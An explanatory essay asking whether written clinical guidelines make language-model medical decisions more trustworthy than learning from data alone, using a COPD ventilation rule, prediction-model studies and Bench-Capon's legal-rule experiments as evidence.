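# Do explicit domain rules make a language model's medical decisions more trustworthy than learning from data alone?

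## What it means to learn a decision from data or to be given a rule

Clinical decision support is software that takes facts about a patient and gives a clinician something to act on, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk or a treatment. Its builders have two long-established ways to put medical knowledge into it. They can collect past cases and use a statistical procedure to find the pattern that connects what doctors recorded with what happened next, or they can make the software follow a rule that experts have already written down. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make that choice less clear-cut, because they are trained on a great deal of medical text and can also take in a written rule along with the patient's record. Whether the rule makes their decisions more trustworthy depends on where in the system the rule sits and what it is compared with.

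### A patient and a rule

The patient has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, and is in hospital with a flare-up (exacerbation). Their arterial blood has a pH of 7.31 and a carbon dioxide pressure (PaCO2) of 58 mmHg, while healthy values are about 7.40 and 40. The breathing muscles are no longer clearing carbon dioxide, and the build-up is making the blood more acidic. Noninvasive ventilation (NIV) supports those muscles by pushing air in through a mask, and often avoids the need for a tube in the windpipe.

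A clinical practice guideline is a published set of recommendations for a condition. The relevant one here is *Official ERS/ATS clinical practice guidelines* (Rochwerg, Brochard and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Respiratory Society and the American Thoracic Society. The committee chose the clinical questions, pooled the trials on each, graded the certainty of the evidence, and agreed on a recommendation and its strength. A strong recommendation means that most patients in the situation should get the treatment, while a conditional one means that different choices will suit different patients. For COPD exacerbations with a pH of 7.35 or below, the committee recommended NIV strongly and with high certainty. In the pooled trials, NIV cut deaths by 37% and the need for a breathing tube by 59%.

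The carbon dioxide threshold comes from a practical note under the recommendation. It advises considering NIV when pH is at or below 7.35, PaCO2 is above 45 mmHg and the patient is still taking more than 20 to 24 breaths a minute despite standard treatment. Boiled down to the two blood values, this becomes a domain rule, meaning an explicit statement, written by experts, of what to decide under which conditions:

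```
if copd_exacerbation and pH <= 7.35 and PaCO2 > 45:
    recommend("noninvasive ventilation")
```

The patient meets every condition, so the rule's output is NIV. But the coded version of even this short, well-known rule omits the guideline's breathing rate and its words about standard treatment.

The 2017 rule is also slightly out of date. *Noninvasive Respiratory Support for Adult Patients with Acute Respiratory Failure* (Goel, Ferreyro and colleagues, 2026), an American guideline published in June 2026, keeps NIV as the standard of care for patients like this one, as O'Rourke (2026) reported in *ATS guideline backs HFNC first-line for hypoxaemic failure*. But it conditionally allows high-flow nasal oxygen (warmed oxygen at high flow through the nose) when the acidity is mild, for example at a pH above 7.25, provided that staff watch the patient closely and can switch to NIV promptly.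 At a pH of 7.31, this patient qualifies for that too, so the new guideline permits an alternative to the preferred treatment, while the 2017 rule gives only one answer.

### Learning from past cases

In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote MYCIN, a famous early program that recommended antibiotics using about 600 hand-written if-then rules. Under one rule, roughly, finding rod-shaped, gram-negative bacteria in the blood of a patient with serious burns counted as weak evidence (0.4 on a scale up to 1) for *Pseudomonas*. Shortliffe took such numbers from doctors' judgement because the data were often too poor to calculate them, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett recount in *The ‘ifs’ and ‘buts’ of AI in healthcare*. Specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions gave it an acceptability rating of 65%, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty.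 Yet no hospital used it routinely, mainly because a doctor had to type in every fact, and getting rules out of experts was slow. Statisticians with patient records could instead estimate the weights from cases. An early example for non-invasive ventilation (NIV), included in the systematic review *Risk prediction models for non-invasive ventilation failure*, is a Spanish model from 2000 that used pH, PaCO2 and level of consciousness and was based on just 34 patients. By October 2025 Akgün, Al-Otaibi and colleagues (2026) could gather fourteen machine-learning studies of the same kind of question, covering 62,221 adults, in *Machine learning-based prediction models for noninvasive respiratory support failure*.

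A task-trained predictor is a model of this sort, fitted to past cases of one task and given no written rules. Liu, Yan and Lu (2026), in *Two-hour dynamic reassessment of noninvasive ventilation failure risk*, built one for patients much like ours. They took 692 COPD admissions at a hospital in Sichuan, all of them treated with NIV, and recorded for each whether NIV had "failed", meaning that the patient went on to need a breathing tube, moved to intensive care or died. To these cases they fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement $x_i$ by a weight $b_i$, adds everything up and squeezes the total into a probability:

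$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

The fitting procedure, not a person, sets the weights so that the model's predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. For our patient, the model would take the blood gases, the breathing rate, some medical history and a second set of measurements made about two hours after the mask went on, and return a number such as 0.20.

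That number is a 20% risk that NIV will fail. It is no recommendation to use NIV, and it could not be one, since every patient in the data had received NIV and the model had nobody untreated to compare them with. To turn the risk into a decision, someone has to add a threshold, and Liu and colleagues decline to offer any of theirs as a validated treatment cutoff. (Other predictors estimate the outcome under each of two treatments. They then have to deal with the fact that doctors chose who got which.)

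Under the model's weights, a score one point lower on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside measure of consciousness, roughly doubles the odds of failure, which would raise a 20% risk to about 34%. The pH at two hours makes almost no difference once the other measurements are included. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the measurements, not to acidity being unimportant. A rule for whom to start on NIV and a forecast of who will do badly on it serve different purposes, so they need not use the same measurements.

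### Three places to put the rule

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training on enormous amounts of text sets these weights so that the model can predict how a text continues. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, describes the two usual ways of adapting a model to a task. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on labelled examples, while prompting changes only the input text. Developers can use either method to give the model a rule.

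Suppose a doctor pastes in our patient's record and asks what to do, without adding anything else. The model generates a likely continuation, such as "start bilevel NIV" with a paragraph of reasons. The answer may well be right, because training data tends to include text like the 2017 guideline and the textbooks and exam questions that repeat it. The model is relying on a rule in the weights, which it had to learn in training and must reproduce when it decides. Developers can also put the rule there deliberately by fine-tuning the model on a guideline's logic. Either way, nobody can look up the threshold of 7.35 in the weights or check whether the model's version of the rule dates from 2017 or 2026.

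So every language model relies on data, and almost every one has also learned some medical rules. A test "without the guideline" measures whatever the model kept from its training. The guideline is itself based on data from trials. It differs from the Sichuan predictor because it draws on randomised comparisons of patients with and without NIV, rather than one hospital's records, and because a doctor can read it.

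A doctor can put a rule in the prompt by adding its text to the patient's record. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, did this with the two-number ventilation rule and asked for a recommendation, a confidence level and a brief rationale. Updating the system then means pasting in the 2026 text. This is an advantage because guidelines differ between regions and change with the evidence. For this reason, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, argue that models should work from a supplied guideline and not from memory alone. But the model still produces its answer by predicting text, so the rule makes "NIV" a likelier answer without forcing it. The model can correctly compare 7.31 with 7.35 and then give more weight to some other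 remark in the notes.

A rule executor is ordinary code that applies the rule, so the same inputs always give the same decision. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MedDEx that works this way. A language model first turns the record into fixed fields, which for our patient would be exacerbation yes, pH 7.31 and PaCO2 58. Code then checks the conditions in order and selects NIV, and the language model writes a treatment plan within that decision. The ordered conditions that lead to a guideline's recommendation are its decision pathway, and MedDEx stores this pathway so that anyone can inspect it. The code cannot detect a wrong input, however. If the language model copies yesterday's pH of 7.38 into the field, the code will withhold the NIV recommendation every time.

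### Three comparisons behind one question

Someone who asks whether rules help could mean any of three experiments. One runs the same language model on the same cases with and without the rule in its prompt. Since nothing else changes, the difference in score measures what the written rule added to what the model had already learned. The gain could be small for a rule as widely reprinted as the ventilation rule and large for a guideline published last month. Finding no difference would not show that rules are useless, because the model may have applied the rule even when it wasn't in the prompt.

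Another experiment compares a language model that is given the rule with a predictor trained for the task. The two systems differ in nearly every respect. The predictor takes a row of numbers and returns a probability, while the language model takes pages of notes and returns a recommendation, and they learned from different data. A hospital can use this comparison to decide which system to buy, but it is much harder to determine from it whether the rule caused the difference in results.

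Another comparison is between a language model that applies the rule and code that applies it. Lu and colleagues made this comparison with MedDEx, using the same guideline knowledge and the same underlying model on each side. If the code does better, that is evidence about whether a model or code should apply a rule, but not about whether to use a rule at all, because both sides used one.

People often cite studies of one comparison as evidence about another. If a language model misapplies a guideline in a test that includes no learned predictor, the result doesn't show that learned predictors are better. Similarly, when code and a language model are given the same rule and the code does better, this isn't evidence that rules are better than learning from data, because both had the rule.

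### Trust, trustworthiness and the measures

Trust is a feeling people have towards a system, and it can differ from trustworthiness, which depends on how well the system performs. *Critique of impure reason* predicts that clinicians will trust a model more if they can see its reasons. This is plausible, but a fluent explanation of a wrong decision can also raise trust. Surveys of doctors can measure trust. To assess trustworthiness, researchers use several measures that compare a system's outputs with what happened to patients or with what experts prescribed.

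Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. A useless system can still have high accuracy when one outcome is common. Liu and colleagues tested their predictor on 232 later patients, and noninvasive ventilation failed in 51 of them, so a program that always answered "no failure" would have been 78% accurate.

AUROC, often shortened to AUC, avoids that problem. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Sichuan model scored 0.804, which means that about four times in five it assigned a higher risk to a patient whose NIV failed than to one whose NIV worked. HACOR, an existing bedside score, reached 0.781 on the same patients. The difference is too small to establish that the Sichuan model was better.

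AUROC, however, measures only the ranking. If every predicted risk were halved, it would stay the same, even though the doctor would see 10% where the true risk is 20%. Calibration measures how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so among patients with a stated risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should go on to fail. Researchers often summarise it with a calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. The Sichuan model's slope of 0.939 is close to 1. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. One in *Application of machine learning models for predicting risk factors of acute exacerbations* reached an AUROC of 0.824 for treatment escalation in COPD but needed recalibration before anyone could take its risks at face value. Akgün and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.84 across their fourteen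 studies, but they found hardly any calibration results and rated every study at high risk of bias, so the 0.84 may lead people to trust these models more than the evidence yet justifies.

The Brier score rewards good ranking and good calibration together. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Say a model gives one patient a risk of 0.8 and NIV fails, and gives another 0.3 and NIV works:

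$$(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04 \qquad (0.3 - 0)^2 = 0.09$$

$$\text{Brier score} = (0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065$$

Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.137, a modest improvement on the score of about 0.17 that would result from giving all 232 Sichuan patients the same average risk of 22%.

Systems that return a recommendation instead of a probability are usually judged by guideline agreement, which is how often their decisions match what the guideline prescribes. A system can agree by luck, say by recommending NIV because our patient is breathless without ever checking the pH, so Chen and colleagues score the steps of the pathway separately from the final answer. A more serious problem is that a decision can match the guideline without benefiting the patient. Recommending high-flow oxygen for our patient would be an error under the 2017 rule but acceptable under the 2026 guideline, even though the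 outcome would be the same. Rochwerg and colleagues accept adherence to a strong recommendation as a possible criterion of quality, but they warn reviewers and courts never to treat their recommendations as dictates. Where a recommendation is only conditional, they expect good doctors to decide differently for different patients, so a system that always followed it would probably get some of those patients wrong.

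## The case for learning from data alone

Doctors have a good written rule for when to start noninvasive ventilation, but much less guidance for predicting which inpatients will go home tomorrow, which emergency patients will need intensive care tonight, or which patients will return within a month. Hospitals do record these outcomes, and people who favour task-trained predictors think those records are enough to work with. They would train a model on past cases, test its predictions on other patients, and trust it as far as the results justify. They don't object to readable reasons, but they think test results are better grounds for trust because convincing medical reasons have often turned out to be wrong.

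### Reliability before reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019. People expect experts to be able to explain their recommendations, and he thinks that is reasonable in some fields. A structural engineer who asks for a thicker beam can point to the loads and the strength of the steel, because engineers understand nearly all the causes involved. Doctors often lack that knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They use both drugs because patients get better on them.

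A convincing explanation can even lead doctors to the wrong treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. Oncologists made a similar mistake with high-dose chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He thinks a hospital that rejects the more accurate of two models because nobody can explain it is putting patients at risk for the sake of explanations that may not be true.

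He adds that doctors are not very transparent either. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses usually goes beyond what the trials tested and relies on associations that nobody else can examine. The doctor can give a reason afterwards, but it may not be what produced the decision. A hospital can at least run a model on thousands of old cases and count its errors.

London wants regulators to treat a model somewhat like a drug, which they approve for particular conditions. He doesn't think high accuracy on one dataset is enough. Developers would have to show that the model works for one named task, on data from varied places and then in a prospective trial against standard care, and hospitals would have to keep checking it afterwards. Nearly all the evidence below comes from old records, so it wouldn't meet his standard.

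The comparison with drugs is probably the weakest part of the argument. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, presents London's view alongside the rebuttal that people often expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built on and the cases it is now used for. If that is right, a model's good record applies only to the place and period in which it was measured, and each new hospital has to test the model again.

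### Formulas against clinicians

The position also draws on much older research in which psychologists compared expert judgement with simple formulas. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining the facts about a person. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. By 1996 they had 136 comparisons covering a wide range of outcomes, and the mechanical method almost always did as well or better.

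Four years later, Grove, Zald and colleagues measured the difference across studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, but it was substantially better in less than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis). A formula is still attractive because it is inexpensive and seldom less accurate than clinical judgement.

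This research favours consistent procedures over impressions, which supports learning from data less than people sometimes assume. A written guideline that code applies to the same facts is also a fixed procedure, so it counts as mechanical, and someone who wants to run rules in code can cite the studies just as well as someone who wants to fit a model. A language model is harder to classify. It is software, but nobody has specified how it should weigh the facts when it reads a record and estimates a risk of 30%, and in that respect it resembles the clinician more than the equation.

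### Boosted trees against GPT-4

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a general language model could replace a predictor trained on local records. In the first task, the models had to predict whether an inpatient would go home within 24 hours, using 28,880 records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. In the second, they had to predict from emergency triage information whether a patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours, using 393,576 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital.

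The task-trained predictor was a set of gradient-boosted trees. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Brown and colleagues kept the default settings and used ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into ten parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other nine.

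The language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were tested on 1,500 cases sampled from each dataset. Each prompt listed the patient's facts and asked for a prediction and how likely it was to be correct. Another version also included five similar past patients and their outcomes.

| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
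| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with five examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |

The trees outperformed the GPT models by a wide margin on both tasks. GPT-4's probabilities for discharge were no more useful than giving every patient a 50% chance of going home, which would produce a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-3.5 had a much better Brier score for intensive care, 0.060, even though its AUROC was close to guessing. It probably answered "no" for nearly everyone, which is usually correct when few patients go to intensive care. The five examples hardly changed GPT-4's ranking of patients but improved its probabilities for intensive care.

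GPT-4 did perform better on fairness, which Brown and colleagues measured by comparing error rates and positive predictions across race, sex and age groups. They place little weight on this result because the model did poorly for all the groups.

The discharge task may have favoured the trees. Many of its inputs came from the audit log, which tracks how staff use the electronic record. Brown and colleagues used boosted trees, the same kind of model that later won, to choose the 15 most useful audit-log measurements. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about blood pressure and very little about any one hospital's audit log. These concerns don't apply to intensive care, where the inputs were ordinary, such as vital signs and earlier visits, and the gap was even larger.

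Brown and colleagues gave the language models facts and sometimes examples, but never domain rules such as guidelines. The study shows that two models, now long out of date, were bad at estimating these risks from a list of numbers, but it can't show whether rules help.

*ClinicalBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 downloadable language models with 11 conventional models and found much the same. For predicting death in hospital, XGBoost, another version of boosted trees, reached an AUROC of 0.960, while the best of the fifteen language models in the main comparison reached 0.873. For readmission, the best conventional model reached only 0.717, but all fifteen language models scored below 0.5, which means they ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Fine-tuning improved the language models on some tasks, but usually not enough to match the conventional models. The conference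 paper dates from August 2026, but the team first posted the work in 2024, and most of the language models are small ones from around that time.

### Newer models and richer records

The evidence is more mixed for newer language models, especially when they can read doctors' and nurses' notes. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of these models with 11 conventional models and five BERT models. BERT models are older, much smaller language models that developers usually fine-tune for each task. Until recently, they were the standard choice for predicting outcomes from notes.

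Using notes from the first 24 hours in hospital, DeepSeek-R1 predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 with 0.898, without any training for the task. The best fine-tuned BERT model, GatorTron, reached 0.880, even though its original training data had included notes from the same database. Zhu and colleagues call the win over BERT models decisive. That seems too strong for this task, because the test set had 200 patients, of whom 20 died, and a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. (The newer models also scored up to 0.979 with discharge summaries, but doctors write those after they know whether the patient survived.)

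With structured records, such as tables of laboratory results and vital signs, the trained models still did better if they had plenty of data. AdaCare, a neural network designed for hospital records, scored 0.943 for predicting mortality when trained on the full dataset, but 0.800 when trained on only ten cases. GPT-4o scored 0.860 with examples in its prompt and 0.762 without them, so it beat the ten-case AdaCare only when given examples. A few cases can be enough for a trained model when the outcome is easy to predict. For COVID-19 patients at a hospital in Wuhan, boosted trees scored 0.994 after training on just ten cases, which left almost no room for a language model to improve on them.

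Brown and her Vanderbilt colleague Bradley Malin also contributed to a more recent comparison, *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which tried to predict which patients sent home from an emergency department would return within nine days and need admission. At Weill Cornell in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each record and then estimated the risk using some examples. It scored 0.746, against 0.723 for boosted trees. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini scored 0.789, against 0.799 for logistic regression. The Vanderbilt sample had only 106 such returns, so that result is closer to a tie than a win for the regression. The regression was much faster, taking about a millisecond per patient, while the language model took more than a second.

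The two approaches at Weill Cornell also made different mistakes. Of 231 patients in a shared test set who returned and needed admission, Gemini identified 30 that the trees missed, and the trees identified 38 that Gemini missed. A hospital might do better by using both.

Studies may disagree partly because they ask models to predict different things. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model that returns a probability directly instead of writing an answer. It beat XGBoost at predicting death in hospital (0.926 against 0.902) but did worse at predicting from triage information which emergency patients the hospital would admit (0.745 against 0.809). Medical texts discuss at length why patients die, but admission depends more on the particular emergency department's habits and free beds, which a model has to learn from local cases.

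At first, the language model's predicted risks of death differed from the observed rates by about 29 percentage points on average. Lee and colleagues reduced this gap to less than one point by adjusting two numbers using data from 50 to 200 local patients. They had already adapted the model on notes from the same hospital database, so it wasn't completely new to the setting.

Language models' answers can also depend on how someone uses them. In *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 0.589 when it answered at once and 0.808 when it reasoned first. Trained classifiers that used a language model only to turn records into numbers still gave steadier results. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, language models were moderately good at ranking the risk of patients in intensive care after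 a brain haemorrhage, but different prompts changed which patients counted as high risk. A fitted model avoids this problem because it doesn't take a prompt.

Trained models also do not always beat simpler methods. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, a conventional model with an AUROC of 0.85, several GPT models and an established clinical score predicted recovery after a brain haemorrhage about equally well. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, XGBoost scored only 0.023 higher than triage level plus vital signs.

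None of these medical comparisons includes the leading language models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from outside medicine. *VRLLM* (2026) reports a test on 10,000 transactions. Without training on the task, GPT-6 Astra classified them far better than earlier models did. But no general model, including GPT-6 Astra, caught any positive cases at the false-alarm rate the researchers needed in production, and they concluded that training on the task was still necessary.

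### When there are only a few cases

Many hospitals don't have thousands of suitable records, and for a rare disease nobody does. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) compares the two approaches when there are only 10, 20 or 50 patients to learn from. Bigan and Dufour, who work at the Paris company TinyPred, used datasets on death from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to lymph nodes, and types of leukaemia. They chose datasets that appeared after GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had finished training, so that neither model could have memorised the answers. They put the training patients and their outcomes in the prompt, and always used a test set of 400 patients.

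With ten training patients, the language models did significantly better than every conventional method on all three datasets. Their AUROCs were between 0.78 and 0.94, about what the conventional methods needed 50 patients to reach. With 20 patients, the language models were still significantly better for sepsis and gastric cancer, but not for leukaemia.

Bigan and Dufour then removed the medical meaning from the prompts. They replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes such as "C1", rescaled the values, and labelled the outcomes 0 and 1. The statistical pattern was still there, but the language models now did no better than the conventional ones. Their advantage had come from prior medical knowledge.

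This weakens the case for learning from data alone. The experiment shows that ten patients were too few to teach a model what it needed. When cases are scarce, medical knowledge from another source helps, and here the language models had it in their weights. Nobody gave them an explicit rule, so the experiment doesn't show that a written guideline would have helped as much or more. Even with their medical knowledge, the models' raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and Bigan and Dufour had to recalibrate them.

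### A language model trained by a hospital

A hospital with a lot of data can also train its own language model. Fine-tuning the model on past cases makes it a task-trained predictor too. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this at NYU Langone Health in New York, as they describe in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They trained models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the hospital's records, mixed with 627 billion from the internet. They then fine-tuned the models on past cases for five tasks: predicting readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, other illnesses and refused insurance claims. The test cases came from 2024, after all the training data.

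The one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 had a mean AUROC of 0.852. A general model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same tasks, reached 0.805. The full DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, reached 0.725, and GPT-4o scored 0.595. Lang1 was also well calibrated. Its main training run cost about $180,000, which a large hospital group could afford.

Lang1 needed fine-tuning on labelled outcomes, as well as training on hospital notes, to produce this result. Before Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it, it performed near or below chance on these tasks, however much text it had processed. The differences between tasks also fit the findings from *MedJev*. Without any fine-tuning, DeepSeek R1 reached 0.942 for death but only 0.604 to 0.711 on the other tasks. Jiang and colleagues suspect that published medical texts already contain most of the signals that predict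 death, while little on the internet would help a model predict which claims an insurer will refuse.

Lang1 also did well outside New York, which partly answers the worry about distribution shift. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on NYU readmissions and tested it on older records from the Boston hospital, its AUROC was only 1.2 points lower than a version fine-tuned on Boston cases. This was a single transfer between two large academic hospitals, and transferring to a small rural hospital could be harder.

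Other teams have also gained from training on cases. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes an open model that slightly outperformed GPT-5 after fine-tuning on hospital notes. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026), fine-tuned language models beat a production-grade set of boosted trees at predicting the long-term failure of transplanted organs. So the strongest current version of the position is that any model, whether a set of trees or a language model, should learn from the outcomes it will have to predict.

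### What the model's predictions depend on

A high AUROC doesn't show which facts about the patient produced the ranking. When Brown and colleagues removed all the demographic information, including age and race, the trees' AUROC went from 0.847 to 0.846 for discharge and stayed at 0.894 for intensive care. The scores would look the same whether the trees had never relied on age or race or other inputs were standing in for them, and Brown and colleagues couldn't rule out the second possibility.

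Suppose that staff open certain pages of a patient's record once they have decided to send the patient home. A model could then predict discharge very well from the audit log, which would help a manager plan tomorrow's beds. But a doctor who wants to know whether the patient is well enough to leave would learn only that colleagues seem to think so. The model might also stop working when the hospital changes its software.

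London discusses a well-known example in which this could have hurt people. Rich Caruana and colleagues had a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Those patients had died less often because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could safely stay at home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that was keeping them alive. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

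London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, which was the question its data could answer. He thinks the mistake would be using it for a different decision without testing it for that decision. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on somebody noticing that the decision is different. More testing on the hospital's past cases wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also gone to intensive care, so the network's low risk estimates for them would have counted as correct.

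## The case for giving the model the rules

Supporters of written rules expect errors like the one about asthma to be common, because a record usually shows what the doctor decided and what happened to the patient, but seldom which conditions the doctor checked. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that notes and case reports therefore teach clinical reasoning only implicitly. A model can learn a lot of medical knowledge from them without learning a stable way to decide. A guideline, by contrast, states both the conditions to check and the action to take.

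The argument rests on two claims. First, a model can score highly without learning the rule that produced its labels, and then fail when the correct decision depends on a condition it didn't learn. Second, a written rule can cover cases that are missing from the training data.

### A benefit with six conditions

The clearest demonstration of the first claim comes from law. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, asked whether a neural network could learn to decide legal cases from past decisions, and whether it would decide them for acceptable reasons. Nobody can check the reasons in an area of law that experts don't fully understand, so he invented a welfare benefit and wrote the rule himself. The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital, and an applicant has to meet six conditions:

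1. The applicant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

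Twelve facts about a person determine which of the six conditions that person meets. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant facts to see whether they would cause problems, and they mostly didn't. A program then generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. For each condition, it made 200 of the ineligible cases fail that condition and filled in their other facts at random.

He trained three networks, with one, two and three layers of units between the inputs and the answer. On 2,000 new cases, they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

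He then tested the conditions one at a time. For age, he took applicants who met every other condition and varied their age from 0 to 100. The output should have been 0 below pensionable age and 1 above it. In the two smaller networks it stayed close to 1 at every age, so even a small child would have qualified. The largest network did respond to age, but its thresholds were far too low, and those for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. None of the three networks responded to distance.

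Bench-Capon's explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a network checks only whether the applicant is the patient's spouse. It correctly rejects the 200 cases built to fail that condition, and also about half of the other 1,000 ineligible cases, which fail it by accident. That makes 700 out of 1,200. If the network checks two conditions it catches 1,000, with three it catches 1,125, and with four it catches 1,175. Only 25 ineligible cases then get through, and every eligible case is still right:

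$$\frac{1200 + 1175}{2400} \approx 98.95\%$$

So a network can ignore two conditions and still be about 99% accurate. The calculation assumes that a random value fails a condition half the time, but some conditions fail more often. For example, if each contribution is paid or unpaid at random, an applicant has paid at least four out of five only 6 times in 32. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* and reported an average of 4.1 failed conditions per ineligible case. A network could therefore reject a typical ineligible case without looking at age or distance. When Bench-Capon tested his networks on ineligible applicants who failed exactly one condition, the networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

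### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues turned his check into a general test of a model's rationale, meaning the conditions its decisions actually depend on. They first measure ordinary accuracy and continue only if it is high enough. An expert then picks a condition and builds a test set in which every other condition is satisfied, so that only this one can decide the answer. Programmers test software similarly, one component at a time.

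They built 40,000 such cases for age and 40,000 for distance. They also trained networks on 50,000 cases as well as 2,400, to check whether the original result came from having too little data. Finally, they tried Bench-Capon's own fix, training on ineligible cases that each fail exactly one condition. The table gives rounded accuracies. Networks with more layers did about as well.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Test where ineligible cases fail one condition | Age test | Distance test |
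|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| 2,400 failing one condition | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 failing one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

A program that refused everyone would have scored 57.5% on the age test, which is higher than the score in the first row. Training on twenty times as much ordinary data helped only a little. The choice of cases mattered much more. Training on 2,400 cases that were each decided by a single condition taught the networks more about age and distance than training on 50,000 ordinary ones, but it lowered their score on the ordinary test by three points.

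With 50,000 of the chosen cases, the age threshold settled at the correct values of 60 for women and 65 for men. Under Bench-Capon's repaired networks, women had still qualified at 45 and men at 50.

The networks could represent both conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the problem to age and distance alone and removed the irrelevant facts, networks trained on ordinary cases scored about 98% or more on every test. Training changes a network's weights in response to its errors, and in the full problem a network that ignored age and distance made almost no errors, so training did little to correct it.

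The same thing happened with a real law. Dutch tort law says when someone has to repair damage they have caused, and Steging and colleagues reduced it to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 different cases. They trained networks on 500 examples covering about 35% of those cases, and the networks reached 98% to 99% on a general test. One condition is that the act must be imputable to the person, roughly that it was their fault or their responsibility. Where it was not, Steging and colleagues report, the network still imposed a duty to pay 87.5% of the time. (Its accuracy on that test set implies something closer to two-thirds, which is still most of them.)

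These experiments favour rules in one respect: every label followed exactly from a written rule, so a complete and correct rule was certain to exist. In medicine, such a rule may not exist. However, Bench-Capon reported much the same results when he blurred the thresholds.

He also raised a good objection to his own result. People tend to apply for a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so real ineligible applicants may fail just one or two conditions, and real data may look more like the repaired training set. Something similar could be true in a hospital, where doctors mostly consider ventilation for patients who might need it. He thought the objection reasonable but inconclusive, because nobody can tell which kind of data they have without knowing the conditions. High accuracy doesn't show which kind it is either, since his networks did equally well with both kinds when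 the test data resembled the training data.

The test and the repair both require someone who already knows the rule, so that person may have little reason to leave the model to learn it from cases.

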